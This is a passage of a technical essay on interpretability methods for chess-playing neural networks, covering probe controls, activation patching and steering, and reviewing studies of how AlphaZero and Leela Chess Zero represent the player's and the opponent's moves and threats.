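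The probe itself may also do some of the learning. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activations. Since these labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

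A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, and only the control showed that the larger one could learn random labels nearly as well.

Chess needs a different version of this test, because most chess positions, unlike words, don't recur. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on a random number for each position, which checks whether a probe can separate arbitrary points. No probe can predict these numbers for new positions. A researcher could instead base the random labels on a feature that recurs, such as the square of the mover's king, so that the probe can memorise them and apply them to new positions.

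*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random control tasks hardly resemble language, since a word like "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for them is a pure memoriser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. For threats, this inference is too strong, because a probe for a could be highly selective in a layer that holds only a − b and still be reading the difference.

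Random labels also don't rule out confounds, which are properties that correlate with the one the researcher wants to measure. Players tend to have more threats when there are more pieces, for example, so a probe for a + b might be detecting the number of pieces. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same place in the chain. The real probes still beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A chess researcher could shuffle threat scores only among positions with the same material and move number. If a probe does no better with the real scores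 than with the shuffled ones, it has found only the phase of the game.

Comparisons of activations need unrelated pairs as a control, because CKA isn't zero for unrelated data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) puts its chance level at roughly the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. For 16,384 activations and 100,000 positions, that would be about 0.16 if the activations all varied independently. In practice they don't, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the chance level grows with a layer's effective dimension, so the researcher has to estimate it for each layer. Gröger and colleagues do this by repeatedly shuffling the pairings and recalculating the score. If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real pairing, the probability of such a score by chance is about 1 in 1,000. A researcher who reports only the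 best layer must also take the best layer in every shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is usually well above the average one. Shuffling only among positions with the same material makes the control stricter.

### Changing the activations

A network may contain information that never affects its play. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe and then showed them boards that no legal game can reach. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models played on them exactly as they did on legal boards. To find out whether a network uses a representation, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

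Activation patching requires two similar positions. In one, for example, the opponent threatens checkmate and the best move is a defence. In the other, a pawn stands on a different square and there is no threat. The researcher runs the network on the harmless position and saves its activations, then runs it on the dangerous position with some activations replaced by the saved ones. If the network stops recommending the defence, the replaced activations were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The opposite procedure, denoising, copies activations from the dangerous position into the harmless one to test whether they are sufficient to make the network play the defence.

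The two procedures can disagree. Denoising misses both components when the network needs one to detect the threat and another to find the defence, because copying in either one alone has no effect. If two components each detect the threat and either is enough, noising misses both, since replacing only one changes nothing. Some networks also have backup components that take over when the usual one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a component.

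Patching traces only what differs between the two positions. If both contain a threat by the opponent, patching can't show where the network represents it. To separate a from b, the researcher needs pairs in which only one of them changes, and the rules of chess often make such pairs hard to construct. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. The attacker can capture the queen, and moving the queen out of the way to prevent this would put the king in check.

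Researchers must also choose how to measure the effect. Studies of Leela, including *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, use the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A fall from 80% to 50% reduces the log odds by 1.39. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures and different ways of altering the input can lead to different conclusions, so a result that holds under only one measure or one way of altering the input is somewhat suspect.

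Steering needs no second position. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction u, usually a probe's weights, to the activations:

h → h + γu

Editing how a layer represents threats can distinguish these possibilities. If the layer holds only the difference a − b between the two players' threats, strengthening the opponent's threats and weakening the mover's are the same edit, so they must have the same effect on the policy in every position. If the layer has separate features, the effects should differ. Strengthening the opponent's threats should favour defensive moves, and weakening the mover's threats should make the network less likely to carry them out.

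Davis and colleagues used steering to remove pieces from their model's internal representation of the board. They subtracted the probe direction for a piece, such as a white bishop on c1, and checked whether the model then gave its probability to moves that were legal without it. By this measure, 88% of the edits succeeded, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Small edits did nothing, and very large ones made the model output nonsense. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, but the edits worked better in earlier ones, so a high probe score is a poor guide to where steering will work.

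The researcher can also erase a direction. If u has length 1, this means replacing h with

h − (u·h)u

and then training new probes on what remains. In a layer that holds only a − b, erasing the probe direction for b removes a as well. If a and b have separate, perpendicular directions, erasing b leaves a intact. Overlapping directions give a mixed result. If their cosine similarity is 0.5 and the threats are independent, erasing the probe direction for b still leaves an R² of 0.2 for b and reduces the R² for a to 0.8. As with patching, the play matters more than the probe scores. If erasing b makes the network overlook mate threats but not its own chances to give mate, it uses the two separately.

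### Edits that produce unnatural activations

All three interventions can produce activations that no real position would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations are points within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. In chess, strong threats by one side might rarely occur together with strong threats by the other. If so, patching a large b into a position with a large a would create a combination that the later layers have hardly ever received.

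This may not matter, since the unnatural part may not affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues also constructed cases in which an edit activates a normally dormant pathway and produces exactly the behaviour the researcher hoped for. The steering test above carries that risk. Even in a layer that holds only the difference, two probes trained on real data won't have exactly opposite weights, and the small mismatch could make the effects differ for reasons unrelated to threats.

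One precaution is to measure how unusual the edited activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the average of the natural activations and Σ describes how they vary together. By default, it flags anything above 2. That threshold suits one or two numbers, but with 256 activations an ordinary position would itself score about 16, so a chess researcher should take the threshold from unedited positions. It also helps to use the smallest edit that has an effect and to compare it with random edits that are equally unusual.

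### A design for opponent-specific encoding

The opponent never varies in ordinary self-play, so a researcher would first have to train a network against different opponents. The design below is a proposal, although others have carried out several of its steps. The closest study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), probed language models for an opponent's strategy and then steered the models, but did not test whether they distinguish a copy of themselves from another player.

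The network would train against a mixture of current copies, older copies and other players. For the older copies, the researcher could use the scheme in *BRExIt*, which also keeps the learner from forgetting how to beat early versions. The other players should include networks that started from different random parameters and reached the same strength. Otherwise, a probe for "copy" might only detect a strong player. The input should not name the opponent, so the network would have to identify it from its moves. For this, the network should receive every move of the game so far, not just the last eight board positions that AlphaZero receives.

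A researcher could hold the position fixed by collecting positions that the network reached by different routes, some against copies of itself and some against other opponents. This is feasible, at least for openings. Davis and colleagues sorted 200,000 move sequences by the position they led to and kept the positions with at least ten sequences. Their model's activations were much more alike within these groups than between them, especially in later layers. An encoding of the opponent would have to be among the differences that remain within each group. If each position occurs equally often against both kinds of opponent, the probe can't identify the opponent from the position alone.

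The researcher would then train a probe to tell copies from other players, and test it on players absent from its training data, because it might otherwise memorise the habits of a few individuals. The most important control is a probe trained on the raw list of moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that such a baseline predicted an opponent's fixed strategy almost as well as their internal probe did, but a fixed strategy is little more than a count of past actions. The baseline stayed near chance for the opponent's type, so there the model must have computed something that a linear probe could not get from the list of moves.

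Next, the researcher would steer the network along the probe's direction, from "copy" to "other player", with the position and moves unchanged. The steered policy p should come closer to the policy q that the network uses when it really faces another player in that position. The researcher can measure the gap with the total variation distance, half the sum of |p(m) − q(m)| over all moves m. When Sobotka and colleagues steered their models towards different opponents' strategies in simple repeated games, the models' play came closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model stayed near 50%.

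Finally, the network would play full games against both kinds of opponent, with the variable set correctly in some games and incorrectly in others. If the variable guides its play, the network should score better against both with the correct setting. Results alone would not be enough, because a model can play well with a poor estimate of its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) studied language models in a two-action game where every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same best reply. The paper also notes that tests on fixed histories leave out how the agent's actions change what happens next, which is a reason to include full games as well as fixed positions.

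If the probe finds nothing, the network may have had no reason to learn who its opponent was. To check, the researcher could train a second network the same way but tell it who the opponent is. If this network predicts results no better than the first, knowing the opponent's identity didn't help with that mix of opponents, and the experiment needs opponents with more distinctive weaknesses.

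## What have concept probes found in AlphaZero?

Much of the evidence about concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network comes from McGrath and colleagues, who released a preprint in 2021 and a shorter journal version in 2022. They wanted to know whether a network that had never seen a human game would still acquire human chess concepts. They weren't comparing the player with the opponent, but many of these concepts apply to one side or the other, so the results also give some evidence about how the network encodes the two sides.

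### Twenty layers over a million training steps

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. They labelled each position with scores from Stockfish's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and with 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at many points in training.

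Using human games kept the positions the same throughout training. AlphaZero's self-play games change as it improves, so if the positions had come from those games, a rising probe score might have reflected changes in the positions rather than in the network.

For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and on random labels. The probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. A second training run gave similar results.

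For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the network's early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation reached an R² above 0.75 at that depth. That total is one side's prospects minus the other's, so even a perfect score would not show whether the network represents the two sides separately.

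### The opponent's mate threats

The most relevant concept is the mate threat, the opponent's ability to give checkmate if the side to move passed. Probe accuracy for this concept rises throughout the network. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero models its opponent's potential moves and their consequences in addition to its own. They are more cautious in the journal version, where they write that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded" and that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's moves.

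They explain that the network has to look ahead, even though the search already does, because a simulation can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces, and the network then has to judge a position in which a recapture is due. The positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors fit this explanation. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to allow for such captures.

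The input doesn't mark mate threats, so to detect one the network has to combine the opponent's possible moves with the escape squares of the mover's king. The result is good evidence that the network contains information about the opponent's options, though not about who the opponent is.

The network's estimate of who is winning probably improves over the layers, which could also explain why probes predict mate threats better at greater depth. A player who faces mate is often losing anyway, so a probe could predict threats partly by detecting bad positions. Balancing the examples doesn't prevent this, because the half with threats would still contain more bad positions. A stricter test would compare positions to which the network gives the same value. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect such confounds.

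### Two material counts and their difference

AlphaZero seems to encode each player's material separately and also to compare the two. Probes could predict either player's material at every layer and every stage of training, but they could predict the difference only after training, and did so better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that later layers encode the difference compactly, so a probe no longer has to add up individual pieces.

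A rough calculation supports this. Their simple material count gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. To calculate one side's total from the raw input, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 on all 64 squares for the other pieces. The weights add up to

48 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328

The smallest penalty tried was 0.003 per unit of weight, which adds up to about 4 for a probe of one side. A probe for the difference between the sides needs weights for both, so its total penalty is about 8.

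Suppose one side's total has a variance of 100, because it falls a lot over a game, while the difference has a variance of only 5, because the players usually have nearly equal material. A perfect probe for one side's total removes a squared error of 100 and adds a weight penalty of 4. A perfect probe for the difference removes only 5 and adds a penalty of 8, so it does worse than always predicting the average. If a trained layer has a few activations that already track the difference, the probe needs much less weight, so the penalty is smaller.

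By the same numbers, the high scores for each player are weak evidence of separate encoding. With these variances, the two players' totals have a correlation of 0.975, so a layer that encoded only their combined material would predict each player's total with an R² of (1 + 0.975)/2, or about 0.99. The separate scores are informative only in layers where the difference between the totals is also predictable. Those layers must contain enough information to recover both totals, which is unsurprising because the input supplies them directly.

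Late in training, however, Stockfish's own material score, which also depends on the position, becomes less predictable in the later layers. The accuracy of the probe for threats also peaks early and then declines. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such quantities in intermediate steps and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Their main analysis of threats covers only the difference between the sides, so it doesn't show whether information about one player's threats lasts longer than information about the other's.

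They also predicted AlphaZero's value output from differences in piece counts, using

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c lists the differences. After 128,000 training steps, the weights came close to the usual values of the pieces. A second version used differences in king safety, mobility, threats and other Stockfish scores. Both versions give the two players equal and opposite weight by construction. The side to move can carry out its threats first, so its threats might count for more, but the fit could not have shown this.

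### Separate factors for each player's moves

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for recurring patterns in the activations. It approximates the 256 activations h on each square as

h ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

where the factors f are the same for all squares and positions, the weights ω vary, and none of the numbers can be negative. With 36 factors for each of 20 layers, this gave 720 to examine.

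One factor seems to mark the squares the mover's pieces can reach diagonally, and another seems to do the same for the opponent's pieces. In the first layer, these factors cover only moves of up to three squares in one direction. Longer moves appear in later layers because the network passes information only between nearby squares at each step. A factor in the third layer seems to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges.

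Separate factors don't quite prove that AlphaZero encodes the two players' moves separately. Its activations can't be negative, since each layer replaces negative results with zero. Let a be the number of the mover's pieces that can reach a square, and b the number of the opponent's. A layer that encoded only the difference a − b would need one activation for max(a − b, 0) and another for max(b − a, 0). The factorisation might then find two factors that look like "my moves" and "your moves".

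Other researchers could settle this by checking the two factors, which McGrath and colleagues published online, on squares that both players can reach equally well. Both factors should be active there if the encoding is separate, and both should be zero if the layer holds only the difference. If the factor in the third layer counts the opponent's pieces regardless of what the mover's pieces attack, that is already evidence for separate encoding.

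The factors also don't show whether the network uses the same method for both players. The architecture applies the same weights to every square, but it has different weights for the mover's input planes and the opponent's. So, at least in the first layer, what the network learns about how the mover's bishops move doesn't automatically apply to the opponent's bishops.

McGrath and colleagues consider an interpretation of a factor definitive only after testing it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. Their interpretations mostly held on the 50 random positions they used to illustrate the factors, but they could not explain most of the factors in later layers.

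### Which concepts allow a comparison?

The appendix to the preprint lists the concepts and the sides for which McGrath and colleagues defined them:

| Versions of the concept | Examples | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mover and opponent | Forks, pins, possible checks, queen captures | One player's score with the other's |
| Mover, opponent and difference | Material, passed pawns, attacked squares around the enemy king | Each player's score with the score for the difference |
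| One player only | Being in check, the opponent's mate threat | None |

The appendix also plots the scores by layer and training step, but McGrath and colleagues compare the two players' results only for piece counts. Equal scores would be weak evidence of separate representations, because a layer that holds only a difference can predict both sides equally well. The 14 of the researchers' own concepts that have all three versions are more useful, though most of them count pieces or pawns. The number of attacked squares around the enemy king is a better candidate, because it depends on what each player's pieces can do.

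Unequal probe scores for the two players would also need careful interpretation. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks the square of an enemy queen whenever the mover can capture it. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where such captures are common and miss the rest. The two players' queens are probably vulnerable on different squares, so their probes could score differently even if the network encoded both queens equally well.

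The study makes it likely that AlphaZero's network contains information about each player's options and a compact comparison of their material. The evidence that the network uses this information is weaker, because McGrath and colleagues did not change any of the activations. In the journal version, they say that such methods show correlation, not causation.

The study also didn't probe for any concepts about the players, such as who the opponent is, although the positions came from games between many different people and the network's input included their recent moves. A probe for the opponent's rating would be simple to add, but it would need a network with random weights as a baseline.

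### Patterns in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the board game Hex. The agent's main network had eight layers. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, which was 9×9 in this study. Black tries to connect the top to the bottom, and White tries to connect the left to the right. Pieces never move, and there are no draws.

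They studied nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. Because the connection holds against every reply, the usefulness of a bridge depends on the opponent's possible replies but not on who the opponent is.

The labels record whether a pattern, such as a bridge, is present, but not whether it belongs to the side to move or to the opponent. The probes therefore can't show whether the network uses one feature for both players' bridges or a separate feature for each player's.

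For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards by placing the pattern and adding random enemy pieces. In the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's own pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, which preserved the information but destroyed the structure of the game. For most patterns, the probes did better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones. They worked best in the final layers when the pattern was already connected to the player's edges and could decide the game, and in the middle layers otherwise.

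In the tests of play, the opponent attacked the pattern and the agent had to find the right reply or lose. By the end of training, it could use all seven patterns that help their owner. The other two patterns mark cells that are pointless to fill, and the agent still filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests. The agent's play in these tests began to improve before the probes' results did, which suggests that search finds the patterns first and the network then learns them from it. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether mistakes in encoding a pattern cause mistakes in play.

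The network's first-layer weights provide a small clue about the two roles. Cells that are neighbours on the board came to have similar weights, although the designers had not given the network information about which cells touch. The main analysis uses only the weights for the current player's pieces, but an appendix examines the players separately. There, the pattern differs slightly for a player's own edge cells, whose weights also resemble those of cells two steps away. Each pair of edges is a goal for only one player, so this may be a simple form of role encoding.

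Hex would suit a direct comparison of the two players because researchers can build the boards themselves. They could independently vary whether each player has a bridge, with all four combinations equally common. This would avoid the correlations between the players' threats that complicate the analysis of real chess games.

### Concepts from lines of play

Later researchers looked for concepts in whole sequences of moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a sparse direction v in the activations h that satisfies

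v·h(x⁺ at depth t) ≥ v·h(x⁻ at depth t), for every depth t

where x⁺ is a position in the preferred line and x⁻ the position at the same depth in a rejected one. If the preferred line avoids something undesirable, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

Both positions in each pair have the same player to move, but that player changes from one depth to the next, and AlphaZero's input changes perspective with it. Suppose a direction u gives the value for the side to move, and the preferred line is worth +0.5 to the player who started it and the rejected line +0.1. After one move it is the opponent's turn, so u gives −0.5 for the preferred line and −0.1 for the rejected one, and the inequality fails. After two moves u gives +0.5 and +0.1, and the inequality holds. Reversing the inequality makes it hold after one move but fail after two.

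A sign-reversed encoding of the players' prospects can't satisfy the formula at both odd and even depths. The formula favours quantities that don't change with the turn, such as how open the position is, or that the network ties to a fixed colour. Concepts found this way are therefore poor evidence about how the network encodes "mine" and "yours". Using only every second depth would remove the problem.

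Schut and colleagues also changed AlphaZero's activations. They took chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and found a direction for each theme. When they added some of that direction to the activations, the policy chose the right move more often, and directions that had done better on test data helped more. This is better evidence that such directions affect AlphaZero's moves than a probe score is. The themes, such as vacating a square for another piece, don't distinguish one player from the other.

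Most of the work was about teaching people new concepts. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, but the study had no control group that practised without the solutions.

Schut and colleagues conjecture, based on how the grandmasters' choices differed from AlphaZero's, that AlphaZero assumes an optimal opponent who knows as much as it does. A human in a drawn position may complicate matters and hope for a mistake, whereas AlphaZero looks for the best move. This is consistent with a network that has no opponent-specific encoding. But AlphaZero's search uses its own policy for both players, so it would tend to produce such play whatever the network encoded.

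*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, by Yoann Poupart, applies a similar comparison to Leela. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of features and represents each set of activations with only a few of them. Poupart's version has 2,048 features, with about 73 active at a time. Its input combines the activations for a starting position with those for a later position in either a good or a bad line. Training encourages some features to be the same for both lines and others to be active in only one.

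The features that were meant to distinguish the lines did so only weakly. A classifier that used them to identify good lines had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.566. With the shared features it was 0.537. (Poupart's discussion has this the other way round from the table of results.)

One feature seems to respond to rook threats by both White and Black. Leela's input always presents the board from the mover's side, so a feature for the mover's rook would work for either colour. In Poupart's two examples, the feature marks a good move for the rook's owner. These examples don't show that it also responds when the opponent's rook makes the threat.

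Poupart recognises that a feature can look different on White's and Black's turns because the program flips the board for Black. For example, one feature mostly marks the square a1 but sometimes marks a8 when the board is flipped. The autoencoder also receives White's pieces first as "own" and then as "opponent's" if White is to move in the starting position and Black is to move in the later one. Poupart suggests pairing starting positions where Black is to move with later positions where Black is again to move.

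The alternation could also help test whether a probe for one side's threats works on the other's. After one move, the starting player's threats belong to the side that is not to move, so lines of play already contain the pairs of positions needed for this test.

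## Does Leela Chess Zero treat its own future moves and the opponent's replies alike?

A plan for two moves of one's own depends on the opponent's reply in between. Leela's network works out some of its own later moves even without search, so researchers can check whether it handles the opponent's replies in the same way. So far, the two look very different. Changing the activations connected with the player's later move often spoils the network's choice of first move, whereas changing those connected with the opponent's reply has little effect. But how the researchers chose positions and measured effects could produce much of this difference even in a network that treats both players alike.

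### A list of activations for each square

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the board's 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chessformer*, a paper on Leela's transformer design, that this lets each list specialise in its own square instead of describing the whole board.

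Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much one square's list takes in from the other's. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and a researcher can read from them which squares supply information to which. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might store future moves on their squares too, which gave them specific places to look.

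### The player's follow-up

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. To find puzzles that require looking ahead, they used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters against 109 million. They discarded any puzzle in which the small network gave one of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also required the full network to solve the puzzle, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles. (Two later studies that reuse the procedure give the thresholds as 5% and 70%.)

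In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6 with check. Black must capture it with the h7 pawn, which exposes the black king on h8. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The target squares of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up are therefore g6, g6 and h4.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made an altered position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the small network's output. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle and patched in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

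The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. In between, the follow-up's target square stood out. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move to g6 depends heavily on what it stores for h4, a square that move doesn't involve.

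That information has to get from h4 to g6 before the network scores the knight move. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), seems to move much of it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight was the one carrying information from the follow-up's target square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the whole network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

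Other heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move and stopped them from passing on information from that move's target square, while leaving the move itself intact. In puzzles with longer lines, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do after the follow-up.

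They also trained a probe to find the follow-up's target square. If t is the target square of the first move, the probe gives each square y a probability proportional to

exp((U h_y) · (V h_t))

where h_y and h_t are the activations for the two squares and U and V are tables of numbers that the probe learns. This copies the way an attention head compares squares. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

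### The opponent's reply

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the target square of the opponent's reply, and they say they are unsure why. In 83% of their puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Patching can't separate the reply from the first move in these puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues separately analysed the remaining 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles. The reply's square didn't stand out in these puzzles either. They also tested whether L12H12 sends information from the follow-up's square to the reply's square. Removing the attention weight between those squares had even less effect than removing the one between the follow-up's square and the first move's. But the effects of the follow-up were also much weaker in these puzzles, so the contrast between the two players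 is smaller than the figures for the full set suggest.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to lines of five and seven moves, counting both players' moves. The player makes the odd-numbered moves and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves share a target square, and studied every group with at least 50 puzzles. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the first move in most groups, and patching that of the seventh had a small effect. Second and fourth moves whose target squares were not shared with another move had no significant direct effect in any group.

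The reply does affect how much the follow-up matters. The follow-up's square had the largest effect when the reply landed on the first move's square, and a smaller effect when all three moves landed on different squares. The effect was smallest when the follow-up landed on the reply's square, as when the player captures the piece that just moved. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move and, less clearly, for the seventh. Such captures may be easier to find without looking ahead, but the result would also fit a network that takes the reply into account without storing it the way it stores its own moves.

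In the appendix to Cruz's paper, probes decoded both players' moves from Leela's layers with high accuracy in puzzles whose five moves all have different target squares. Accuracy generally peaked at layer 13. It fell for moves further ahead, except that the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's fifth.

The high accuracy for the reply is weaker evidence than it seems. Probes on a network with random weights also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so some of the reply can be predicted without anything the network has learned. The low score for the fourth move might come from the puzzles. Lichess guarantees that the player has only one winning move at each step, but a losing opponent can have several equally bad moves, and the puzzle lists only one. If the player has the same winning answer to all of them, the fifth move would be easier to predict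 than the fourth.

### Why the reply's square may have no effect

Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious. If Black has to capture on g6, the network may need little computation to predict the capture, and removing the result from any single place may do no damage. Their selection of puzzles favours this explanation, because it requires the player's moves to be hard for the small network and the reply to be easy. Cruz says this filter is meant to keep the study focused on the player's own moves, since the opponent's could confound the results.

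The seven-move puzzles provide a partial check, because Cruz dropped the requirement that the small network find the reply. The opponent's squares still had no significant effect. But long puzzles often consist of checks and threats that leave the opponent little choice, so most of these replies may have been obvious. A better test would select positions where the small network misses the opponent's best reply and the full network finds it.

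Jenner and colleagues' other suggestion is that suppressing the best reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse. The value of a first move, from the player's viewpoint, is

min over replies r of (max over follow-ups f of V(r, f))

since the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, and the player then picks the best follow-up. Suppose that after the best reply, the player's best follow-up is worth +0.9 and the next best −0.6. If the network overlooks the best follow-up, the first move appears to be worth −0.6. If it overlooks the best reply instead, it has to assume some other reply, and every other reply leaves the player with at least +0.9. The first move then looks as good as before or better.

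A network that used the same method for both players would therefore still show a large effect for its own follow-up and none for the reply, so the patching results are poor evidence that Leela handles its own moves and the opponent's differently. If the explanation is right, patching the reply's square should sometimes raise the log odds of the first move, especially when the opponent's second-best reply is much weaker. An average over all puzzles could hide these increases.

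The alteration may also leave the reply unchanged. In the knight sacrifice, Jenner and colleagues altered the square h6. If the alteration put a black pawn there, Black would still capture the knight on g6, but the follow-up would change because the pawn would stop the rook on h4 from giving check. Patching in the stored reply would then have no effect, however much the network relied on it, because the two replies would be identical.

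One new set of positions could address both problems. The first move should win in the original position but fail in the altered one to a new defence, whose target square neither of the player's moves uses. A researcher would then patch that square's activations from the altered position into the original. If Leela stores replies on their target squares, the patch should carry over the defence and make Leela less likely to choose the first move. An effect close to 1.88 would show that replies matter about as much as the player's own moves. The defence should also be one that the small network fails to find, to rule out the possibility that Leela only registers an obvious threat.

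If this experiment also found nothing, the network might be storing replies across many squares. Cruz favours a similar explanation, suggesting that the network encodes the opponent's moves less directly. A researcher could test this by patching several squares together, or by changing only the part of the activations that the reply probe reads, on every square at once. Measuring the effect on the follow-up as well as on the first move would help. If changing the stored reply makes the follow-up probe predict a different square, the network probably uses the reply to work out the follow-up.

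To study how Leela weighs the player's own options, Cruz selected 609 puzzles from about four million in which Leela gave similar probabilities to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the square of one follow-up often made the other first move more likely, so the network seems to compare the two lines. An equivalent test for the opponent could use positions with two plausible replies to the same first move.

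### Separate features for own and enemy pieces

These experiments test for moves, whereas Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for any recurring features in a newer Leela network called BT4. They trained simpler replacements for the network's two main components, its attention heads and feed-forward layers. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on a square at a time. Many of these features depend on whose piece is involved.

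Lin and colleagues checked their interpretations by writing a rule for each feature and comparing it with up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active. The table gives some of their results.

| Whose piece | Squares on which the feature is active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
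|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's | Knights | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Own | Squares a knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Own | Squares a bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's | Squares a rook defends along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Own | Squares where the queen or a rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Opponent's | Squares where the queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
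| Opponent's | Squares where a rook or the queen threatens check within two moves | 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% |

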